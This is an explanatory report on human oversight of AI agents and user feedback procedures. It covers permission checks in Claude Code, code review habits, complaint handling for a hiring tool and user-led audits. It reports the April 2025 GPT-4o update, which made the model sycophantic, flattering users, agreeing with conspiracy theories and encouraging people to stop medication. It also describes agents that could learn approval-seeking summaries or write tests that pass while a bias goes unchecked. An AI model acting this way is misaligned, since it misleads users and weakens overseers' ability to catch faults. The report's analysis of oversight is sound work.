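Many users had already found ways to avoid the requests. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar habits among Codex users.

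Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated check by default. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users handle fewer requests, which may make each one easier to take seriously, but Claude Code doesn't ask them about dangerous actions that the check wrongly allows.

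### Interrupting an agent

People who stop approving each action may still watch the agent and step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this in Claude Code when manual approval was still the default. New users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong.

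That is plausible, but an interruption isn't always a safety check. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). In another 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories. Users also have more opportunity to interrupt an agent that no longer pauses for approval, so the interruption rate could rise even if they watched no more closely than before.

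The agent can also involve the person by asking a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but not when it is confident in a mistake, the same weakness that the insurance tool's threshold had.

People were also less involved in harder work. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. People may have reviewed some of the other actions later, outside Anthropic's view. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of all actions were irreversible, so a later check could still help in most cases.

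### Reviewing finished work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, researchers interviewed 17 programmers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. They found four kinds of oversight:

- setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task;
- agreeing a plan with the agent;
- watching it work;
- reviewing what it produced.

The programmers rarely watched an agent work. Most gave it small tasks that finished quickly, so they concentrated on planning beforehand and reviewing the results afterwards. When they noticed an agent going wrong, some found it easier to stop it and start again with new instructions than to correct it partway through.

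How closely the programmers reviewed an agent's code depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line, because colleagues might need to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Several found an agent's code hard to review because they hadn't written it. Whenever the agent fixed one problem, they had to check all of it again in case something else had changed.

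They used four shortcuts to save time. They checked the agent's plan instead of its code, assuming the agent had followed the plan. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. And when they didn't know a subject well, they tended to trust the agent. One, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

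Each of these shortcuts fails in predictable circumstances, although they are reasonable for a prototype and nobody can read everything. Suppose an agent rewrites part of the hiring tool and also writes the tests. The tests might confirm that every score is between 0 and 100 and that the tool runs quickly. The tool would pass them all while taking 15 points off applicants with career gaps, because nobody asked for a test of that.

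The interviews can't show how common these habits are. Twelve of the 17 programmers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and all of them were fairly experienced with agents. They also described the small tasks that agents were given in mid-2025. Reviewers now often check the results of much longer tasks, so they are probably more tempted to skim.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* provides weak evidence about how often finished work gets no recorded review. It examined 230 changes by agents that projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, had accepted in May and June 2026. GitHub showed no human reviewer for 44.3% of them, though the person who ran the agent may have read the code before submitting it.

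### Whether supervising agents weakens the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents gradually erodes the abilities people need to oversee them. Someone who hands over most of a job gets less practice at it and knows less about the state of the work. Frequent requests for approval lead to "approval fatigue", in which the person stops paying attention to what they are approving. They are then poorly prepared when a rare and serious failure occurs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983 and called it an irony of automation.

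They also worry about a feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent using users' approval as a sign of success, the training will reward whatever tired users find easiest to approve. The agent may learn to write confident, simple summaries that discourage questions. This depends on how developers use the data, and they could avoid the problem by checking approvals against a separate measure of whether the action was right.

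There is better evidence that people's attention fades than that they lose skill. Within a single session, Anthropic's testers became much worse at spotting dangerous commands, but they may have recovered after a night's sleep. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite for longer-lasting harm comes from chatbots, older kinds of automation and programmers' own accounts. The programmer who shipped the feature in Go illustrates a related risk, that people never acquire the skill. But the rise in interruptions among experienced users of Claude Code suggests that at least some people get better at knowing when to step in.

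Mitchell and colleagues give two replies to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The first is that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a complicated plan is already under way. The second is that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The first reply seems stronger, since people can adapt to a fast-changing tool if they can see its mistakes and get prompt feedback.

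Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help, but unlike others, they don't expect these to solve the problem, because a tired person may not read them. They also argue that better-behaved AI will still need oversight, because an agent that serves people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail one of them.

Some proposals for improving oversight at work try to save human attention for decisions that need it. Automated checks would handle whatever requires no judgement, and people would review related actions together instead of one at a time. Employers would schedule breaks, have staff regularly do the task without AI, and drop productivity targets that penalise careful checking.

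They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer notices. Unlike an override rate, this would give an employer a direct estimate of the share of errors the overseer catches. A firm could add a few invented applications with obviously unfair scores to a recruiter's pile each month, and arrange a break or retraining if the recruiter missed them. But this is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers might use the results to judge performance or assign blame. Recruiters who know about the test may also learn to spot the planted cases without getting better at spotting real ones.

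## User feedback procedures: from complaint to correction

A *feedback procedure* is a written process for collecting, sorting, investigating and answering reports about an AI system, so that a problem one person notices reaches someone who can fix it.

Suppose a firm rejects everyone who scores below 60 on a hiring tool, including an applicant who scored 52 and had spent two years out of work caring for her father. She suspects that the software counted the gap against her, so she writes back to ask for someone to read her application again.

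### Feedback, incident reports and appeals

The firm could treat her message as *feedback*, information about how the tool works that could help improve it. It could also be an *incident report*, which alerts the firm to actual or narrowly avoided harm and may require it to act urgently or notify the authorities. The message is also an *appeal*, because she wants a new decision.

The firm should handle the applicant's message as both feedback and an appeal from the start, and open an incident if she turns out to be right. If it were filed only as feedback, the developer might fix the tool in the spring, but she would stay rejected. An appeal alone might get her an interview, but the tool would go on marking down everyone else with a career gap.

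### Which documents are in force

Several published documents describe feedback procedures, but few are binding. The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. It comes with a playbook of suggested actions. Measure 3.3, an item on feedback in the playbook's *Measure* chapter, covers both reporting problems and appealing outcomes.

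NIST is revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Trade associations have asked the government to keep the framework's core structure, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). Measure 3.3 may well remain, since it mentions none of these subjects, but the playbook's advice on fairness is less likely to.

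The State of Oregon's *User Feedback* (2026) is a two-page attachment to the state's AI policy, first issued in June 2026. It covers AI systems that the state builds or configures, and its rules for higher-risk uses are still under development. *Human Feedback Loop for AI Systems*, from the open-source software foundation FINOS, is voluntary guidance for banks and other financial firms.

The UK's *AI Management Essentials tool* was a draft self-assessment questionnaire for companies. After a consultation that drew 65 responses, the government announced in February 2026 that it would not publish the tool, according to DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool*. DSIT, the department responsible, plans simpler guidance for small and medium-sized firms instead. The draft is still useful for comparison because it is unusually specific about how to answer people who complain.

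In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) list 119 measures for training engineers and ethics reviewers. They present the list as an aid to thinking and encourage readers to adapt it.

Memorandum M-25-21, from the White House budget office, binds US federal agencies and is still in force. Agencies that use "high-impact" AI must give end users and the public a way to provide feedback, where appropriate, and must separately offer appeals to the people affected. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports mixed results from an inquiry to 28 agencies. For example, the State Department's inventory listed no appeal process for two high-impact uses, and the Department of Energy reclassified two of its uses as not high-impact, which exempted them.

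These duties might not apply to the hiring tool either. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for federal employment decisions. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to evaluate applicants generally isn't high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review supplies the justification for the decision.

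This is reasonable if the review is independent. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, objects that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without formally deciding it. Counsellors in the Polish job centres had the final say but hardly ever used it, which is a reason to take the objection seriously. OPM's reading assumes that the official's review works and removes the duty to offer a feedback channel that could reveal when it doesn't.

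The documents leave different steps open:

| Document | Who can report | What leads to a correction | Reply to the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, Measure 3.3 | End users and affected communities | The organisation decides | None specified |
| State of Oregon | State employees and the public | Repeated issues | A human response, for higher-risk uses |
| FINOS | All users, or a chosen group of experts | The organisation decides, based on severity, frequency and impact | What changed, where appropriate and feasible |
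| *AI Management Essentials* (abandoned) | Employees, users and outsiders | Limits that the organisation sets | A response within about 72 hours, and the outcome |
| Prégent and Grinbaum | Users | Any bias that the organisation identifies | None specified |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | End users and the public | The agency decides | A human review for people who appeal, when appropriate |

### Submitting the complaint

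The applicant has never used the hiring tool, so she could not complain through a procedure open only to users. The recruiter could report the problem for her, but not if the firm rejects low-scoring applicants without anyone opening their files.

*AI Management Essentials* includes a question on whether people can report anonymously or in confidence. Anonymity would suit a recruiter who is afraid to criticise a tool that their manager chose. Confidentiality would work better for a job applicant, because the firm needs to identify her application to reconsider it, but only the intended recipient could connect the complaint to her name.

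Under Oregon's guidance, the feedback form sits inside the tool or in the page footer and appears after the output. This works well for a chatbot because the person who asks the question also sees the answer. The applicant sees only a rejection email, so she needs the link to the form in that email.

A general email inbox is the simplest alternative. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a second memorandum from the White House budget office, accepts one as a way for federal staff to send feedback to the companies that supply their language models. An inbox costs almost nothing, but messages may lack the details an investigator needs.

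Oregon's form starts with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Anyone who chooses thumbs-down then picks a category: wrong, incomplete, unsafe, unclear or other. They can also describe the problem, attach files and leave an email address. The applicant would have to choose "wrong" or "other", because the list doesn't include "unfair". If she didn't add a description, her complaint would look the same as one about a misspelt job title.

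The firm should add her score, the version of the tool and whether a recruiter read her application, since she cannot know these. It may also have relevant evidence that nobody submitted. FINOS recommends looking at *implicit feedback*, such as whether users accept or ignore the AI's suggestions. Recruiters who keep inviting low scorers with career gaps are disagreeing with the tool, even if they never fill in a form.

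### Sorting the complaint and finding an investigator

Someone now has to decide how urgent the complaint is. FINOS suggests ranking reports by severity, frequency, potential impact and fit with the organisation's strategic goals. The applicant's complaint would rank low on frequency, because she is the only person who has complained, but high on impact. Ranking by strategic goals is risky, because a firm whose main goal is to hire faster could use it to postpone any complaint whose correction would slow hiring.

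Oregon expects the system's owner to have a way of rating severity but doesn't supply a scale. For the hiring tool, the firm might use "low" for a typing error in a summary, "medium" for one misread degree and "high" for anything that could lower the scores of a whole group. The applicant's complaint would then count as high even if nobody else had complained.

The result may also depend on who sorts the complaints. When Prégent and Grinbaum tried out their training, participants had trouble matching concrete problems to ethical requirements. People with a legal background quickly focused on privacy and discrimination, while many engineers began with technical robustness. An engineer might therefore file the applicant's complaint as a possible error in reading dates, and a lawyer as possible discrimination. Both could be right, so it would help to have two people with different backgrounds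 read the serious complaints.

In Oregon's procedure, the product owner or a delegate reviews the reports. The owner knows the system well and can act quickly, but may have chosen it and be reluctant to fault it. NIST's playbook recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. It also includes a question that any firm should be able to answer: does the person who receives an ethical concern have the authority to modify, limit or stop the AI?

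At the hiring firm, no single person has all of that authority. The head of recruitment can stop using the scores but can't retrain the tool, and the developer, who can, may never hear about the complaint. The firm's contract should therefore require the developer to investigate complaints that the firm passes on and report back by a set date.

Other firms that use the tool have the same problem and may not know it. CSIRO's *Implement inclusive and transparent feedback mechanisms for stakeholders*, a guideline from Australia's national science agency, recommends that relevant stakeholders be able to share warnings about harmful incidents. A developer could send such a warning to all its customers without naming the applicant or the firm.

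### Turning a complaint into evidence of bias

So far the firm knows only that one applicant thinks the tool treated her unfairly. She could be wrong about the reason, since she hasn't seen her score or anyone else's. To find out, the investigator has to turn her suspicion into a claim that a test could disprove, such as "the tool gives lower scores to people with a career gap".

The developer can start by running the date-shifting test on the applicant's CV. If the score stays at 52, the gap probably wasn't the reason she was rejected, although the firm may still have been wrong to reject her. If it rises to 67, the gap lowered her score by 15 points and kept her from getting an interview.

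The result for one CV might be a fluke, so the developer repeats the test on several hundred. If the penalty is general, the developer then checks whom it affects. If 30% of female applicants and 10% of male applicants have such a gap, women are three times as likely as men to be penalised for it.

The test cannot show whether the penalty is unfair. Someone has to decide whether two years away from work makes a person worse at this job, and the managers whose ratings trained the tool are not the best people to ask. A complaint becomes evidence of an ethical problem when the investigator has measured an effect and can explain why it is wrong.

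NIST's playbook comes closest to describing this process. It recommends analysing feedback with experts in the field and checking it against measurements of the system's trustworthiness, including fairness. Elsewhere it recommends comparing results across groups, for example by age, gender or disability. However, the playbook is a long list of suggestions that the reader has to connect.

Prégent and Grinbaum also list most of the parts a feedback procedure needs. Users can challenge outcomes that seem discriminatory, staff check whether the AI treats comparable cases consistently, and focus groups look for the source of any unfairness. But readers choose the measures that suit their own situation, so a firm could set up the complaint channel and skip the consistency checks.

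FINOS recommends a channel for reporting outputs that seem biased or unfair, but leaves the organisation to determine whether they are. *AI Management Essentials* covered unfair outcomes and complaints in separate sections. A company could have truthfully answered "yes" to every question in both without using a complaint to look for unfairness.

The definition of bias also matters. OMB's memorandum on language models requires agencies to let staff report outputs that break two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. These principles would clearly cover a chatbot that slips political opinions into its answers, but probably not a hiring tool that marks down carers, even if it ran on a language model. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency should be able to end the contract, a stronger sanction than most feedback procedures have. The memorandum expires in December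 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### Correcting the tool or switching it off

Suppose the tests confirm the penalty for career gaps. Oregon's guidance says that before continuing to use a system, its owner should be able to make this promise about user feedback: "a human will actually see it, and repeated issues will change the system". That is a good minimum, but waiting for repeated complaints is a poor way to handle this kind of fault. Most rejected applicants never learn why, so the firm might wait years for a second complaint about career gaps.

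Prégent and Grinbaum instead recommend corrective action whenever the organisation identifies bias, however many people have complained. They also suggest setting thresholds in advance at which the system stops or a person takes over. *AI Management Essentials* included a question on whether the company had defined conditions under which it would stop using its AI. Both leave the thresholds to the organisation, which makes sense because a reasonable limit for a hiring tool would be far too loose for a medical device.

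The hiring firm could set a rule that if a test shows the tool lowers scores for a reason unrelated to the job, recruiters stop using the scores until the developer has fixed and retested the tool. Agreeing on this rule beforehand is easier than doing so with 300 applications waiting.

Fixing the tool helps only future applicants. The firm also needs to find rejected applicants who had a career gap and scored between 45 and 59, because an extra 15 points would have taken them to 60 or more. It can then reread their applications, although some of the jobs will have gone to other people.

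### Answering the applicant

*AI Management Essentials* suggested 72 hours as a rule of thumb for responding to a concern, a figure borrowed from the GDPR's deadline for reporting data breaches. Three days is enough to confirm that the complaint has arrived, name the person handling it and say when to expect a result. It is probably not enough to test several hundred CVs, and a firm that tried to close every complaint in that time might skip the test.

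The draft also recommended telling people how the organisation will process their report, when it has finished, and any direct outcome of the report. The applicant would therefore receive both the new decision on her application and the firm's findings about the tool. She could get the decision within a week or two and the findings a month later.

The firm's lawyers may be happy to send the first but reluctant to send the second, because an admission that the tool penalised career gaps could help other applicants sue. In the Workday case, attorney-client privilege kept the company's bias-testing data from the people suing it. But if the firm stays silent, users may stop reporting problems because the effort seems greater than the effect. FINOS calls this *feedback fatigue* and recommends telling users what earlier reports changed.

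### Adding complaints to the tool's measurements

Measure 3.3 is unusual in requiring organisations that follow it to build feedback into how they evaluate the system. For the hiring tool, the most useful change would be to add the date-shifting test to the developer's checks before every release. Otherwise the penalty could return the next time someone retrains the tool on managers' ratings.

NIST's playbook also recommends measuring the feedback procedure itself, for example by tracking the types of appeal and their results, how many people take part, and how many know that they can. For software faults more generally, it suggests recording how long it takes to respond and to repair the fault. At the hiring firm, a fast response and a slow repair would suggest that complaints are reaching the firm but being delayed on the way to the developer.

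The number of complaints means little without these other figures. If the firm rejects 1,000 people and two complain, the tool may be working well, or hardly anyone may have noticed the link in the email. The firm could ask a random sample of rejected applicants whether they knew they could complain. FINOS treats a sustained fall in reports as an early warning that the procedure is failing, because the people who still report may no longer be representative.

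## Which ethical problems user feedback finds and which it misses

Even a well-run feedback procedure only helps with problems that someone notices and reports. For an AI tool, the number of reports to expect is

expected reports = uses × fault rate × share of faults that people notice and report

A firm normally knows how often people used the tool and how many reports they sent, but not how often faults occurred or what share of them users reported.

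### How a disparity can disappear

Suppose the hiring tool scores 10,000 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fault rate | 2% | 4% |
| Faults | 200 | 400 |
| Share of faults noticed and reported | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected reports | 2 | 2 |

Group B gets twice as many wrong scores as the other group, but its members are half as likely to report each one, perhaps because they don't expect a reply. The firm receives two complaints from each group, so it sees no difference between them.

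Chance can hide a disparity too. If both groups reported 1% of faults, the firm would expect two complaints from group A and four from group B. But with numbers this small, group B would have about a 27% chance of sending no more complaints than group A.

To find the disparity, the firm needs outcome data, a record of what the tool decided for each group and whether it was right, regardless of who complained. It could have someone check a random sample of 1,000 scores from each group. The checker would find about 20 wrong scores in group A and 40 in group B, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The firm could also use the sample to estimate what share of errors people report. If 2% of group A's scores are wrong, 10,000 scores contain about 200 errors, so two valid complaints mean people reported about 1% of them.

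User reports alone can sometimes show that a system fails one group more often than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system affects. For example, applicants with career gaps might make up 20% of applicants but send 35% of complaints, which is 1.75 times their share. They may just complain more readily. But if the firm can safely assume that they send at most 1.25 times as many reports per fault as the average applicant, then they experience faults at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as the average applicant.

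It is hard to know what reporting rate to assume for each group, because reports alone don't show how readily its members complain. In the table, group B makes up half of the applicants and sends half of the complaints, so nothing looks wrong. Someone who knew that its members are only three quarters as likely as average to report a fault could calculate that its fault rate is 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 times the average. The method is therefore good at detecting harm to people who complain a lot but may miss harm to people who don't. When two groups suffer equally, it also tends to detect harm to the larger one first.

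The researchers tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, taking the reports in the order they arrived. One version of the test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after only 61 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected.

This result is impressive, but vaccine reporting has advantages that a hiring firm lacks. Health professionals and manufacturers must report some events, and the government knows roughly how many people of each age and sex have had the vaccine. The researchers also knew in advance which side effect to look for.

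### What one person can notice

A single user can recognise offensive output and plain errors from one example, so one report can be enough. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how a programmer found that Google Photos had labelled his Black friends "gorillas".

People can detect unequal treatment only by comparing cases. An entrepreneur noticed that the credit limit on his Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although she had the higher credit score and they filed joint tax returns. The couple could compare limits because they knew each other's finances. Most people who suspect discrimination have only their own result. *The Best Ends by the Best Means* (Tjikhoeri, Olson and Guzmán, 2024), a study of app reviews, quotes a LinkedIn user who had never received a job contact through the site and felt sure that tech companies did not hire African Americans.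 The user may have been right, but one person's record is not enough to establish discrimination.

People may also be unsure whether they have anything to report. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that participants in an earlier study hesitated to call an algorithm's behaviour harmful without knowing how it had treated other people.

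Harm to people who are not users may go unreported. The same paper describes a hospital system that collects reports from healthcare workers about an AI tool they use to write up medical appointments. A patient whose notes contain the wrong dose might never read them, and if the doctor misses the mistake too, nobody will report it.

### When users compare cases

Users sometimes solve the problem of comparison by working together. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague, and the site's automatic cropping showed only the lighter-skinned man. He swapped the two sides of the picture and got the same result. Others then ran their own tests, including one who put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image. The preview showed McConnell wherever he was placed. When someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might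 be the cause, the tester swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell.

Twitter had tested its image-cropping software for bias before using it and had missed the problem that users found. After the publicity, the company said it would rely less on machine learning for cropping and give users more control. The users had no access to the software's code, but they could change one feature of a picture at a time and see the result immediately. Job applicants can't test screening software this way, because they can't submit the same CV twice with different dates and see both scores.

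Someone had complained about the same cropping software in January 2019, when it cut off the heads of two women in a picture but not those of two men. Few people joined in, and the complaint had little effect. The people who started the two investigations had similarly large followings, and Shen and colleagues leave open why only one investigation attracted many participants.

Public attention is also a poor guide to whether a suspicion is correct. Small businesses accused the review site Yelp of hiding their good reviews unless they bought advertising. They discussed it on Yelp's own forums, attracted wide publicity and sued, but the lawsuits failed and nobody proved the bias. Guests on Booking.com found that a hotel they had given the lowest mark for everything still scored 2.5 out of 10, but they could not talk to one another on the site, and the problem got little publicity. Booking.com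 eventually lowered the minimum score to 1.

These are four of the 15 cases that Shen and colleagues collected. They started with well-known cases and searched the news and social media for more, so their collection shows what users can achieve but not how often they succeed. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes later behavioural studies of how users, alone and together, find harms that expert-led audits miss.

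An organisation can also compare users' experiences for them. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate number of the reports, and people who didn't speak English were the worst affected. No single viewer could have discovered either pattern. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.

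Dai, Raji and colleagues argue that this kind of pooling should be a standard part of evaluating AI systems after release. They contrast it with bug bounties, which pay people for finding faults, and with the wider set of flaw-disclosure methods that Longpre and colleagues surveyed in 2025. Bug bounties usually deal with reports one at a time. A developer could correct an applicant's score, then do the same for twenty more, without noticing that they all had career gaps.

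### What people write in app reviews

App stores hold millions of public comments, so they are a convenient place to count ethical complaints. In *Fairness Concerns in App Reviews*, Rezaei Nasab, Dashti and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to search 9,475,506 reviews of 108 Android apps that use AI. It identified 91,974 reviews (0.97%) as being about fairness.

Many of these reviews had little to do with discrimination. The most common complaints were that an app worked better on other devices, for example by offering dark mode only on iPhones, and that it treated users' own videos or posts unfairly. Users also complained about racial and gender discrimination, advertisements and subscription prices.

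Fairness came up in 1.76% of reviews of communication apps, 0.39% of those of finance apps and 0.16% of those of business apps. These percentages don't show whether finance apps are fairer, partly because people can easily see that a friend's phone has better features but rarely learn whether a bank offered someone else a better loan. The apps also do different things, and some categories contained only one app.

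The apps' owners replied to 4,911 of the fairness reviews, about 5%. Some replies were standard apologies, and the study did not measure how many complaints led to a correction.

Tjikhoeri and colleagues looked for a wider range of ethical problems in reviews of ten popular apps, including Facebook, Uber and LinkedIn. Only one of the first 50 reviews they picked at random contained an ethical concern, so they used keywords to find more. Of the 3,101 reviews they then labelled, 62% contained an ethical concern. Censorship, identity theft and safety were the most common concerns, and transparency, accessibility and sustainability were the least common.

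Complaints about accessibility were rare, but they averaged the most up-votes from other users, about 108, compared with 16 for ethical concerns in general. A firm that counts only complaints could miss how many people agree with them.

*Beyond Keywords* (2024) points out that keyword searches also limit researchers to terms chosen in advance, and someone who has been treated unfairly may not use the word "unfair". Sorathiya and Ginde (2026), in *Exploring Ethical Concerns of Mobile Applications from App Reviews*, surveyed 37 studies of this kind and found that many concentrated on privacy and security, while fairness, accountability and safety received much less attention. They think researchers have favoured the concerns that are easiest to measure. The imbalance is therefore weak evidence of which problems matter most to users.

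Some problems appear in reviews as praise. Tjikhoeri and colleagues counted comments about using an app constantly as signs of addiction. These reviews averaged about 4 out of 5, compared with 1.2 for complaints about censorship. Some of the comments were harmless exaggeration, especially those from fans of the second-hand clothing app Vinted. But a company that checks only its low-rated reviews for problems will miss a harmful feature that people enjoy.

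### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Approval ratings can even help cause a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions.

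OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the thumbs data had probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

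The checks before release also relied partly on users' approval. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, which answers they preferred and how they used it, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI's other tests also generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

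The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained online, and some shared examples of the model agreeing with conspiracy theories or encouraging people to stop taking their medication. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

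OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and thanked the people who had spoken up. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the ratings look good. It also considered an extra testing phase in which volunteers could give direct feedback.

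Users supplied both the ratings and the complaints, but a thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer when they read it. A complaint can explain what was wrong with the answer, and it can come from someone other than the person at risk. For example, a user who wants to stop taking medication may be pleased when ChatGPT agrees, while a stranger who sees the conversation online may be alarmed.

OpenAI did not publish a test that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so how much of the sycophancy that data caused is uncertain. The company was also watching its own usage data that weekend, so the public complaints may not have been what persuaded it to act. Dai, Raji and colleagues suspect that the complaints helped a great deal, because likes and reposts on Twitter showed that many people had the same problem.

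This fault was unusually easy to report because it affected people across many kinds of use, and the examples were often funny or shocking enough to share. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a fault that affected only one in 10,000 of them would have reached 50,000 people. If one in 1,000 of them had posted about it, there would have been 50 posts, probably in different words and places, and OpenAI could easily have missed that they described the same fault.

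Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives and partners whose long conversations with ChatGPT seemed to have fed spiritual delusions. Many of these cases had begun weeks earlier, so the April update could not fully explain them. The stories reached national magazines but did not lead to as quick a correction, probably in part because there was no single update to reverse. Dai, Raji and colleagues also speculate that individual stories are less convincing evidence of a fault in the system than thousands of similar posts.

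### What feedback adds to testing

The best argument for user feedback is that it covers situations no tester thought of. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software. After release, users complained that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches", a problem the team had not tested for.

Feedback can also reveal that people are using a system in a new way. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support on a public ChatGPT forum had already grown substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, according to a later analysis summarised by Dai, Raji and colleagues. The posts could not show how common such use was,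 but they could have prompted OpenAI to look at its own data.

These cases establish that feedback finds some faults that testing misses. Several stronger claims have no measurement behind them in any of these studies:

- *People report most serious faults.* The studies count complaints, but none measures what share of an AI system's faults people report.
- *A feedback channel makes a system safer or fairer.* None of the studies compares similar systems with and without one.
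- *A more varied group of users finds more problems.* Shen and colleagues suggest this, and it is plausible, but they base it on case studies.
- *Pooling reports leads to corrections.* Dai, Raji and colleagues give examples where it did, but no success rate.

NIST recommends that organisations evaluate whether outside feedback helps their staff see an AI system's risks more clearly. The hiring firm could do this by putting a complaint link in a randomly chosen half of its rejection emails. It could then check the scores behind every complaint and compare how many real faults the complaints from each half revealed. If the half with the link revealed hardly any more faults than the other half, the firm would know not to treat a lack of complaints as good news.

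## Reviewer oversight: appeals, ethics boards and outside evaluators

A complaint about the hiring tool may need two kinds of reviewer. A *case reviewer* re-examines one decision, as an appeal officer does when rereading the applicant's CV. A *system reviewer*, such as an ethics board or outside evaluator, examines the tool or the organisation behind it.

Case reviewers, whom Laux would call second-degree overseers, normally act only if the affected person appeals. System reviewers can look for faults that nobody has complained about, but they usually need the organisation to give them access.

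### The right to a human review

When someone demands human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR, the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. The EU's data protection authorities set this out in guidelines they revised in 2018. The hiring firm's appeal officer would therefore have to consider the applicant's explanation that she was looking after her father, not just confirm that the software had calculated her score correctly.

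The EU's Digital Services Act gives people similar rights when a platform removes their post or suspends their account. They can complain to the platform, which is not allowed to decide complaints by automated means alone. They can also take the dispute to an out-of-court body. Meta's users have a further option, the Oversight Board, which picks a small number of appeals to decide.

| Case reviewer | Who appoints them | What they see | What they can order | Who can overrule them |
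|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring firm's appeal officer | The firm | The application and anything the applicant adds | A new decision on that application | The firm's managers, or a court |
| Platform's complaints staff | The platform | The post and the user's complaint | The return of the post or account | The platform's managers, or a court |
| EU dispute body | Its own management; a national regulator certifies the body | What the user and the platform submit | Nothing binding | The platform can decline to follow the decision |
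| Meta's Oversight Board | At first Meta and the co-chairs it chose; now the Board selects new members | The post, the user's statement and Meta's reasons | The return or removal of the post | Nobody at Meta, unless obeying would break the law |

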